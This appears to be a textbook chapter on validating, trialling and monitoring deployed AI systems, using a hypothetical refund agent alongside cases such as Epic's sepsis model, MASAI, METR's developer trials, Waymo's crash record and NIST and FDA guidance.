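A system can learn the habits of the place where its developers built it, such as how soon nurses record a temperature, and be less accurate elsewhere. A well-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

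Researchers then tested the model on patients at their own hospitals, in a 2021 study and several others. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUROC in these external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. At the low end, the model was no better than chance at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not.

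Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with outcome labels that didn't follow clinical criteria.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own patient records. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

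| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But thresholds differ so much between hospitals that a hospital can't safely use another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with local thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

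These figures also exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour of care when no blood count was available. The researchers measured how well the model predicted sepsis, so the study can't show whether the alerts helped anyone survive. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

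A vendor's report of 97% accuracy at three other shops is encouraging, but the agent may not be as accurate at this one. The shop's own test on 400 requests was an external validation of the vendor's claim. If the shop later lends the agent to a sister company that sells furniture, that company needs to run its own test, because a scratched sofa raises different questions from a broken kettle.

### Shadow running

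In shadow running, the agent receives live requests and decides how to handle them, but its payments and messages go only to a log. Staff handle the requests as before. The shop finds out whether the agent can deal with Monday's slow tracking service and this month's products, and its mistakes don't affect customers.

The four health systems shadow-ran the old version instead of the new one. After they switched their alerts to Epic's second version, the software kept calculating the original's scores in the background, so Wong and colleagues had both versions' scores for the same patients.

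Deciding the same cases twice also saves the shop a lot of work. Suppose the agent shadows 5,000 requests over two weeks and reaches a different decision from staff in 350. Where the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases can't affect the difference between their accuracies. Experienced reviewers therefore need to settle only the 350. Say they find the agent right in 160, staff right in 150, and neither in 40. The agent is ahead by (160 − 150) / 5,000, or 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin is

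1.96 × √(160 + 150) / 5,000 = 0.7 points.

At worst, then, the agent is about 0.5 points behind staff, well within the 2 points the specification allows. However, the 350 cases don't show how accurate either the agent or staff are. If both wrongly refuse refunds for lost parcels, they will agree on every one. The shop still needs reference answers for a random sample of the cases where they agree.

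Shadow running also can't show how customers respond to the agent. Customers reply to what a member of staff wrote, so the log is realistic only up to the agent's first reply. Shadow running doesn't test whether a real payment goes through either.

### Field tests with recruited users

The shop can study longer conversations before release by recruiting people to use the agent with test orders. NIST also recruited users for the pilot of ARIA, which tests applications at three levels: model testing with a fixed list of prompts, red-teaming, and field testing, in which people use the application for their own ordinary purposes.

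NIST (2025) used three scenarios: a travel planner that had to give factual information, a television guide that had to avoid revealing plots, and a meal planner that had to respect dietary needs. The fixed prompts for the travel planner were questions about getting from Gaithersburg to Baltimore by public transport, and then about how the answer would change for a friend in a wheelchair. Red-teamers tried to get the planner to invent landmarks or routes, while field testers planned trips they might actually take.

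Annotators then judged the pilot's 508 conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers answered questionnaires. NIST combined the judgments and answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The published examples cover one application per scenario.

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
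| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because their tasks differ. But within each column, the three levels give different results. The travel planner and the television guide looked less risky under the fixed prompts than in ordinary use, while the meal planner looked more than twice as risky. The meal planner's eight prompts were unusually demanding, and included requests for burgers suitable for a coeliac patient and for a recipe where "the more raw, the better".

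Field testers and annotators disagreed too. The travel planner's risk score was 1.67 based on field testers' answers and 3.06 based on annotators' reading of the conversations. Perhaps people who need directions often can't tell that the directions are wrong. The television guide scored higher with field testers (5.00) than with annotators (3.58).

Three applications are too few to establish how the levels generally relate, and the annotations were uncertain. In 111 of 741 judgements made before calibration, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. Still, the pilot gives the shop no reason to assume that a good score on stored requests will carry over to conversations. Recruited users in a field test also differ from real customers because they aren't waiting for their own money.

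### Releasing the agent to a small share of requests

Once the agent acts on live requests, its mistakes cost money. If an unnoticed fault makes it pay wrongly in 10% of cases, the shop might lose 60 each time. Over a month, that would come to about 600 if the agent handled 1% of requests, compared with 60,000 if it handled all of them.

A small share of traffic also exposes fewer faults. At 1%, the agent handles 100 requests a month. The chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 20 is then over 99%, but the chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000 is about 10%. For the rarer fault, the chance rises to 39% at a 5% share and 86% at 20%. This is why a release has several stages, each long enough to expose faults that the previous stage was too small to find.

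The software should choose the requests at random. Managers may prefer to start with easy ones. This puts customers at less risk, but the shop will learn little about how the system handles hard requests, and it should repeat the early stages when it adds them.

Utah's prescription trial moved from stage to stage without published thresholds. The shop can do better by writing down its stopping rules before the release begins. For example, it could stop if the agent makes six or more wrong payments in its first 100 cases. An agent with a true wrong-payment rate of 2%, the most the specification allows, would trigger this rule by chance about 1.6% of the time, while one with a rate of 8% would trigger it about 82% of the time. One double payment should stop the release at once, because it means the payment code has failed. Before the first live request, an engineer should also confirm that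 the shop can switch the agent off and return its open cases to staff.

### Comparing the agent with staff by random assignment

Suppose a shop resolves refund requests faster in the month after the agent's release. The agent may be the cause, or the Christmas returns may have ended. Randomly choosing which requests go to the agent separates these explanations, because season, product and type of customer then affect both groups equally, apart from chance differences. A staged release that assigns requests this way is already a randomised trial, provided that the shop records the same outcome for both groups.

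The outcome should be something customers care about. The shop might count a request as correctly resolved if the customer gets what they are entitled to within two days and doesn't have to write again. Say staff achieve this for 80% of requests, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 84%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the power) of finding a rise of 4 points if there is one. The number of requests for each group is

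*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.80, *p*₂ is 0.84, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rate and power. This gives 7.84 × 0.2944 / 0.0016, or just under 1,450. The shop receives 2,900 requests in about nine days. To detect a rise of only 2 points, it would need about 6,000 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

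If the agent takes only 20% of requests, the same statistical power requires about 860 requests for the agent and 3,420 for staff, or nearly 4,300 in total. An even split is quicker but exposes more customers to an unproven agent.

Requests that the agent hands over must still count in the agent's group. Moving them to the staff's group would make the agent look better and the staff look worse, because the requests handed over are the hard ones. The shop should wait for the planned number of requests before it tests for a difference. A manager who checks every morning and stops at the first significant result will often find an improvement that isn't there. Somebody should still check the safety limits daily.

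#### When staff learn from the system

Randomising individual requests works if the agent and staff work separately. It can mislead when the agent helps staff, for example by drafting decisions for them to approve. Suppose each employee sees drafts for a randomly chosen half of their requests. After a few days of seeing drafts that cite the carrier's record, they start checking that record for the other half too.

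Suppose the drafts raise correct resolutions from 80% to 84%, but staff learn from them and carry half of that improvement over to requests without drafts. The trial will then compare 84% with 82% and show only half of the real benefit. With 1,450 requests per group, the chance of detecting any difference falls from 80% to about 30%, so the shop might drop a useful tool.

The shop could instead randomise by employee, so that each person always gets drafts or never does. But one person's results tend to be similar, so the shop has to divide the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, as it did for repeated runs. If each employee handles 100 requests (*m*) and the correlation between their results (*ρ*) is 0.02, the divisor is about 3. Each group then needs about 4,300 requests, and so 43 employees. A shop with a dozen refund staff can't run that trial alone. It could join with other shops,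 or randomise by request and report that the result is probably an underestimate.

### MASAI: breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

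Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports earlier results of 29% more detected cancers and 44% less screen-reading work. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening met the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin, which required the top of the interval to be below 1.20.

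The headline 12% reduction, based on roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, is not statistically significant, and the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%. The results better support the conclusion that the AI saved a great deal of work without a large rise in missed cancers. Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

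MASAI also shows how long outcome trials can take. The researchers enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and published the main result in January 2026, by which time clinics could buy newer software.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses a language model to read what the officer enters in the patient's record and gives green, yellow and red alerts to warn of possible mistakes.

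In a large 2025 study in Kenyan clinics, an AI tool cut diagnostic errors by 16% and omissions in patients' histories by 32% (Citizen Digital, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimates that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. Every surveyed clinician who used it said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial.

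In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes for 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. They randomised the 103 clinical officers, because an officer's work with the tool would likely affect their work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the assistant's group and 401 to the other, while another contributed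 90 and 585. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The assistant may therefore help a little, but the trial was too small to tell. Agweyu and colleagues' central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, even ignoring similarities among patients of the same officer, and the trial had about 4,700. They estimate that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000.

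Expert reviewers did rate the notes written with the assistant higher, and judged their diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. This agrees with the 2025 study, but the reviewers saw only what officers had written down. An officer who writes fuller notes after a prompt may score higher without treating the patient differently. Rates of correct antibiotic use didn't differ detectably, and patients were equally satisfied. Average spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the language model cost.

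Officers' responses to the alerts may explain part of the weak effect. The reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. Penda's clinics also had regular audits, so they had less room to improve than most. The trial used GPT-4o. A newer model might give better advice, but that won't help much if officers don't follow it.

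### Software developers who believed AI made them faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*), so a manager who relied only on their opinions would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

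METR started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

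The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. Bowley rightly objects to posts that cite the 18% as a measured productivity gain, because the interval around that estimate includes zero. AI tools were probably speeding these developers up by late 2025, but the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

Self-reports don't replace controlled trials. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

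METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make refusals more likely and reduce statistical power. The shop's problem is easier because its software can assign each request on arrival, before any employee sees it. The shop should also run the comparison early, while staff are still willing to work without the agent.

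### Failures too rare for a trial

If the agent does well in the comparison, the shop can give it every request outside the hand-over list, except perhaps a random 2% that still go to staff to keep the comparison current. Only full use produces enough cases to measure very rare failures.

Self-driving cars are the classic example. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for RAND how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover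 that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock, as quoted in Fortune (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not gather the evidence before release by test-driving alone and would need other methods as well.

#### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since come close to RAND's figure, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

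| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them by where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

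Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, dismisses Waymo's mileage as tiny beside the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Waymo replies that the precision of the comparison depends mainly on its own miles and crashes, and on the size of the difference. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes over that mileage, compared with about 1,020 predicted by the benchmark, and chance can't explain a gap that large. The campaigners have a stronger case on deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison, which is why Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately.

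Another objection is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo accepts that this explains part of the benefit, but says that its figures also include injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

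The benchmark also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it can show whether Waymo's cars crash less than the present mix of drivers, but not whether they drive better than a careful person. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers. A study with the insurer Swiss Re comes a little closer by using recent car models for comparison, and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. But nobody randomly assigned journeys to Waymo or human drivers, and Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day.

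Waymo also has an interest in the result, so an independent analysis is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes across all companies met that standard.

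In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the type studied per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes. The IIHS analysis relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The study's abstract says the method of classifying reports will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

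Crash counts can mislead without mileage. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell. Likewise, a shop that doubles the agent's share of requests should expect twice as many wrong refunds, so it should compare wrong refunds per request the agent handles.

A long record also covers more than one version of a system. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions because dividing them would leave too few miles for each version. It judges new versions by separate checks before each release. The refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. To show that the agent pays known fraudsters in fewer than one request in 50,000, the shop would need 150,000 requests without such a payment. Collecting them would take 15 months, and the developer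 will probably have replaced the model by then.

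## Monitoring in operation and checking again after changes

The shop's tests and trials describe the agent, the requests and the refund policy as they were at the time, and all three will change. The shop therefore has to keep measuring the agent's performance, find out what has changed when the measurements change, and repeat the checks whose results no longer apply.

### What to watch and how soon it arrives

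| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State-check failures | Within minutes, or five working days for a pending refund | Wrong decisions that the agent carried out correctly |
| Changes in the requests | The same day | Whether the agent handles the new requests well |
| Overrides by staff | The same day | Errors that staff don't notice or never see |
| Scores from the random review | Within a week | Rare faults |
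| Complaints | Days to a month | Wrong payments, which few customers report |
| Later outcomes, such as disputed card charges and proven fraud | One to three months | Errors too small for anyone to pursue |

The fast signals cover many requests but are weak evidence of whether the decisions were right. The slow signals are closer to what the shop cares about, but the agent may pay the same fraudster for two months before the fraud is proven.

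Overrides are the hardest to interpret. If staff reject twice as many of the agent's decisions in March as in February, the agent may have gotten worse, or a strict new employee may have joined the team. When overrides change, the shop should check the random review, which has a written standard.

Every log entry should include the versions of the model, prompt, policy text and tools used for the request. Without them, the shop may see that errors rose on Tuesday but not that they all came from the new prompt.

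### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts what people monitor into six categories, drawing on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. NIST published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4.

| Category | NIST's question | An example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of requests handled correctly |
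| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed connections |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Messages written to trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
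| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers lose out |

Effectiveness falls mostly under functionality. Workshop participants had more trouble deciding how to measure functionality than what to measure. One obstacle was missing ground truth, because correct answers for live cases often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. Another was setting a baseline for normal performance and deciding how far the system may depart from it before somebody acts. Participants also found it hard to detect drift and tell when a model had become stale. They lacked systematic ways to compare models, and tracking performance over long periods took extra work.

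Participants also said that automatic surveys tend to be ignored or answered only by unhappy users, and that nobody may know what to do when monitoring detects an anomaly. They disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and excerpts, so their report can't show how common each problem is or which remedies work. Their literature review also stopped in June 2025. The report is most useful as a list of questions that a monitoring plan has to cover, and the shop can answer several of them with fairly simple statistics.

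### Four kinds of change

The same fall in accuracy can have different causes, and they need different remedies.

The mix of requests may change. For example, after a carrier's warehouse burns down, the share of requests about lost parcels might rise from 8% to 16%. The right decision for each request stays the same, but the agent gets more of the kind it handles less well.

The right answer may change while the requests stay the same. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60 for Christmas, refusing a return on day 45 is correct in October but wrong in December. Researchers usually call this "concept drift" and a change in the inputs "data drift".

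Customers and staff may change their behaviour because of the agent. Once people learn that "it never arrived" leads to a quick payment, more of them may say it about parcels they did receive. These false claims are worded like honest ones, so software that compares the wording of messages with last year's will not detect them. Staff might, for instance, start handing all the awkward cases to the agent on busy days.

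Finally, the vendor may change the model or the software that runs it, and the same request then gets a different answer.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration asked how people measure medical AI in use, and treated data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for one thing. That works for a broad question, but a deployer has to separate them. Retraining on recent requests may help when the inputs have changed, but would do harm if the recent decisions followed an outdated policy.

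Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because every request can be used without anyone labelling it. The shop receives about 2,300 requests a week. If 8% normally concern lost parcels, the weekly share will rarely fall outside 6.3% to 9.7% by chance. A lasting rise to 10% would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of pushing the share above 9.7% in the first week.

A change in the inputs may hardly affect accuracy, though. At the accuracies from the pre-release test, a rise in lost parcels from 8% to 10% of requests lowers the agent's overall accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.8%. If the shop started selling gift cards and the agent got every request about them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by about two percentage points, even if gift cards made up only 2% of requests. An input alarm is therefore a reason to label some of the new requests, not evidence of how well the agent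 is doing.

### A control chart for the weekly review

Suppose staff review 100 random requests each week and normally find that the agent handled 95% correctly. Some weeks will give 97% and some 92% without any change in the agent. A control chart, which factories have used for about a century, separates this ordinary variation from a real fall. Because staff miss some errors, the chart tracks the rate they record rather than the true rate, and it works only while they stay equally careful.

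The lower limit is usually three standard errors (three "sigma") below the normal rate:

0.95 − 3 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.885, or about 88.5%.

The shop investigates when a week's result is below the limit, which here means 12 or more errors in 100 requests.

If the agent's true rate then falls to 92%, it makes 300 more errors a month. But the chance of 12 or more errors in a week's sample is only about 10%, so the alarm takes nearly ten weeks on average. With 400 reviews a week, the limit rises to about 91.7% and the chance of an alarm rises to about 38% a week, so the average wait is less than three weeks.

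Sudden failures are much easier to find. If accuracy falls to 80%, even the smaller sample will exceed the limit in the first week about 99% of the time.

#### Adding up small excesses

Much of the information in the weekly reviews goes to waste on this chart, since it treats each week separately. Four weeks with 8, 9, 7 and 10 errors would raise no alarm, though together they are well above the normal five a week. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

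*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 7),

where *x*ₜ is the number of errors in week *t*. The 7 lies between the normal five errors and the eight that the shop wants to detect. In a normal week the total usually falls back to zero, and the shop investigates when it reaches 6. For the four weeks above, the total is 1, 3, 3 and then 6, so the alarm comes in the fourth week.

The limit of 6 makes false alarms about as rare as on the first chart, so the comparison is fair. The last column shows the number of extra wrong decisions between the fall to 92% and the alarm.

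| Chart | Reviews a week | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall to 92% | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | 100 | 230 weeks | 9.7 weeks | 670 |
| CUSUM | 100 | 230 weeks | 5.5 weeks | 380 |
| Three-sigma | 400 | 480 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 180 |

The CUSUM nearly halves the delay without any extra reviews. However, it has to be set up for a particular size of fall, and it is slightly slower than the three-sigma chart to detect a sudden collapse. The shop can run both on the same data, but this will produce a few more false alarms.

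#### A shaky baseline

All these figures assume that the normal rate is 95%. If the true rate is 94%, and the shop set its baseline during slightly better weeks than usual, the three-sigma chart will give a false alarm about every 60 weeks instead of every 230. An error of this size is quite likely, because a baseline from 400 reviews has a margin of about ±2 percentage points. People at NIST's workshops raised this problem with baselines. The simplest remedy is to collect more reviews before setting the limit.

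The baseline should stay fixed until somebody decides, with reasons, that a different level is acceptable. If the shop recalculated it every month from the latest results, an agent that lost 0.3 points a month would lower the baseline as it declined and might never cause an alarm. The chart detects changes in performance, so it can't replace the acceptance criteria. An agent that is stable at 91% will not cause an alarm on a chart with a 91% baseline, but it still fails the shop's specification.

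### False alarms from looking often

With 100 reviews a week, the three-sigma chart has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each week, or about 20% over a year. A manager who instead tests for a fall every week at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

Watching more figures also produces more false alarms. If the shop keeps 20 such charts, for different products, languages and types of request, it should expect four or five false alarms a year from an agent that hasn't changed at all. It could lower all the limits, but then it would miss more real falls. It is usually better to keep a few main charts and confirm an alarm with fresh cases before changing anything. If 200 newly drawn requests show the normal 95%, the first result was probably chance.

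Double payments are an exception, because one is enough to act on.

The shop should write down who responds to an alarm and what they check, in order. They should check the measurement first, since a new reviewer or a new LLM judge can change the scores even when the agent performs the same. They should then check the change log and the mix of requests, followed by the failed cases. If 9 of 13 failures concern gift cards, the agent needs a rule for gift cards and has not declined in general.

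### When labels come late or never

Complaints about last week's decisions are still arriving this week, so recent weeks look better than older ones. Suppose that half of all complaints arrive within a week of the decision, 80% within two weeks and nearly all within four. If last week's decisions have drawn 20 complaints so far, the shop should expect about 40 in the end, with a 95% margin of roughly ±18. It should compare that estimate with the totals for earlier weeks, or compare the 20 with the number earlier weeks had drawn by the same point.

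This correction assumes that customers complain as quickly as before. If the agent's messages now include a link for objections, complaints will arrive sooner and the shop will overestimate the final number.

For some decisions, no label ever arrives. The shop can then estimate accuracy from something it sees for every request, such as the agent's stated confidence. Say that labelled cases show the agent to be right 97% of the time when it is confident and 77% of the time when it isn't. If 90% of requests are in the confident group, the overall rate is

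0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 77% = 95%.

When the confident share falls to 70% the next month, the same calculation gives 91%, so the shop gets a warning before anyone has labelled a case.

The method works as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same, which is plausible when only the mix of requests has changed. It fails when the right answer changes. Suppose the shop extends its return period to 60 days but nobody updates the agent's policy text, and 6% of requests fall between day 31 and day 60. The agent will refuse them with the same confidence as before. Its true accuracy will fall to about 89%, while the estimate stays at 95%. Reviewers could also miss these errors if their written standard still has the 30-day limit.

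Changing the model also makes the estimate unreliable, because the new model may be right more or less often than the old one at the same level of confidence. A pass rate from an LLM judge, corrected for the judge's errors, has the same weakness. These estimates are useful between reviews but can't replace them.

They can make estimates from the same number of reviews more precise, which is one aim of the "label-efficient" monitoring research that Rao and colleagues mention. In the example above, the shop could draw 22 of its 100 weekly reviews from the unconfident group and 78 from the confident one, then weight each group by its real share. This would give about the same precision as 124 random reviews. The gain is modest because the confident group is so large that it contains most of the agent's errors.

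### Three faults at Anthropic that users noticed first

In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three faults in how it served its models. The first began on August 5 and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Changes to the serving software on August 25 and 26 caused two more faults, one of which could make the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

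Users found the problem, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating only when complaints persisted in late August, and released a fix for the first fault on September 4, 30 days after the fault appeared. Its own evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

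A deployer would have had little chance of seeing the first fault in a weekly review. Even if every affected request had failed, an agent's accuracy would have fallen only from 95% to about 94.2%, and the three-sigma chart with 100 reviews would have had about a 1% chance of raising an alarm each week.

For a more sensitive check, the shop can choose 100 stored requests that the agent has passed in every one of many trials and run them against the live service each night. Almost any failure is then a sign that something has changed. If a fault made 0.8% of requests fail, one night's run would have a 55% chance of including a failure, and a week of runs would almost certainly include several. Faults that only sometimes spoil an answer would take longer to detect.

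The case also shows that keeping the same model version does not guarantee the same quality of answers. The model had not changed, but because of faults in the software around it, a customer who had requested the same version throughout August would still have had worse answers.

### Deciding in advance which changes are allowed

The shop or its developer also makes some changes on purpose. Making them without any retesting would be reckless, but repeating every test after each small edit to the prompt would take too much work. The FDA has a useful model for deciding how much to retest, because makers of medical devices have the same problem. They normally have to submit a new application for a significant change to an authorised device, which is slow for software they want to improve several times a year.

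A US law from December 2022 allows a way around this, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its planned changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). An earlier version (December 2024) describes the plan's three parts in detail.

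The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance the maker expects from them. The modification protocol describes how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, including acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address the risks. The maker of a patient monitor might, for example, plan to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor catches at least as many emergencies as before.

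Before introducing a change, the maker checks whether the plan lists it and whether the maker has followed the protocol. If both are true, the maker records the change and goes ahead. Otherwise, the maker probably needs a new application. Failing to meet a performance criterion in the plan is a deviation, and the FDA warns that selling a device after a deviation can be illegal. The maker also has to tell users about the plan, through labelling that says the device may change and, where appropriate, includes a version history.

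The shop has no regulator to approve its plan, but the head of customer service can sign one. It might look like this:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording of messages to customers | Format rules and a review of 50 messages |
| Prompt or policy text | Regression suite, plus new reference answers wherever the policy has changed |
| Payment code or other tools | State checks, including a repeated payment call and a lost connection |
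| New version of the model | Everything in the pre-release test, new labels for the LLM judge, shadow running and a staged release |
| New LLM judge | The new judge's verdicts on messages that staff have already labelled |
| New kind of request, higher payment limit or new language | Outside the plan: revise the specification first |

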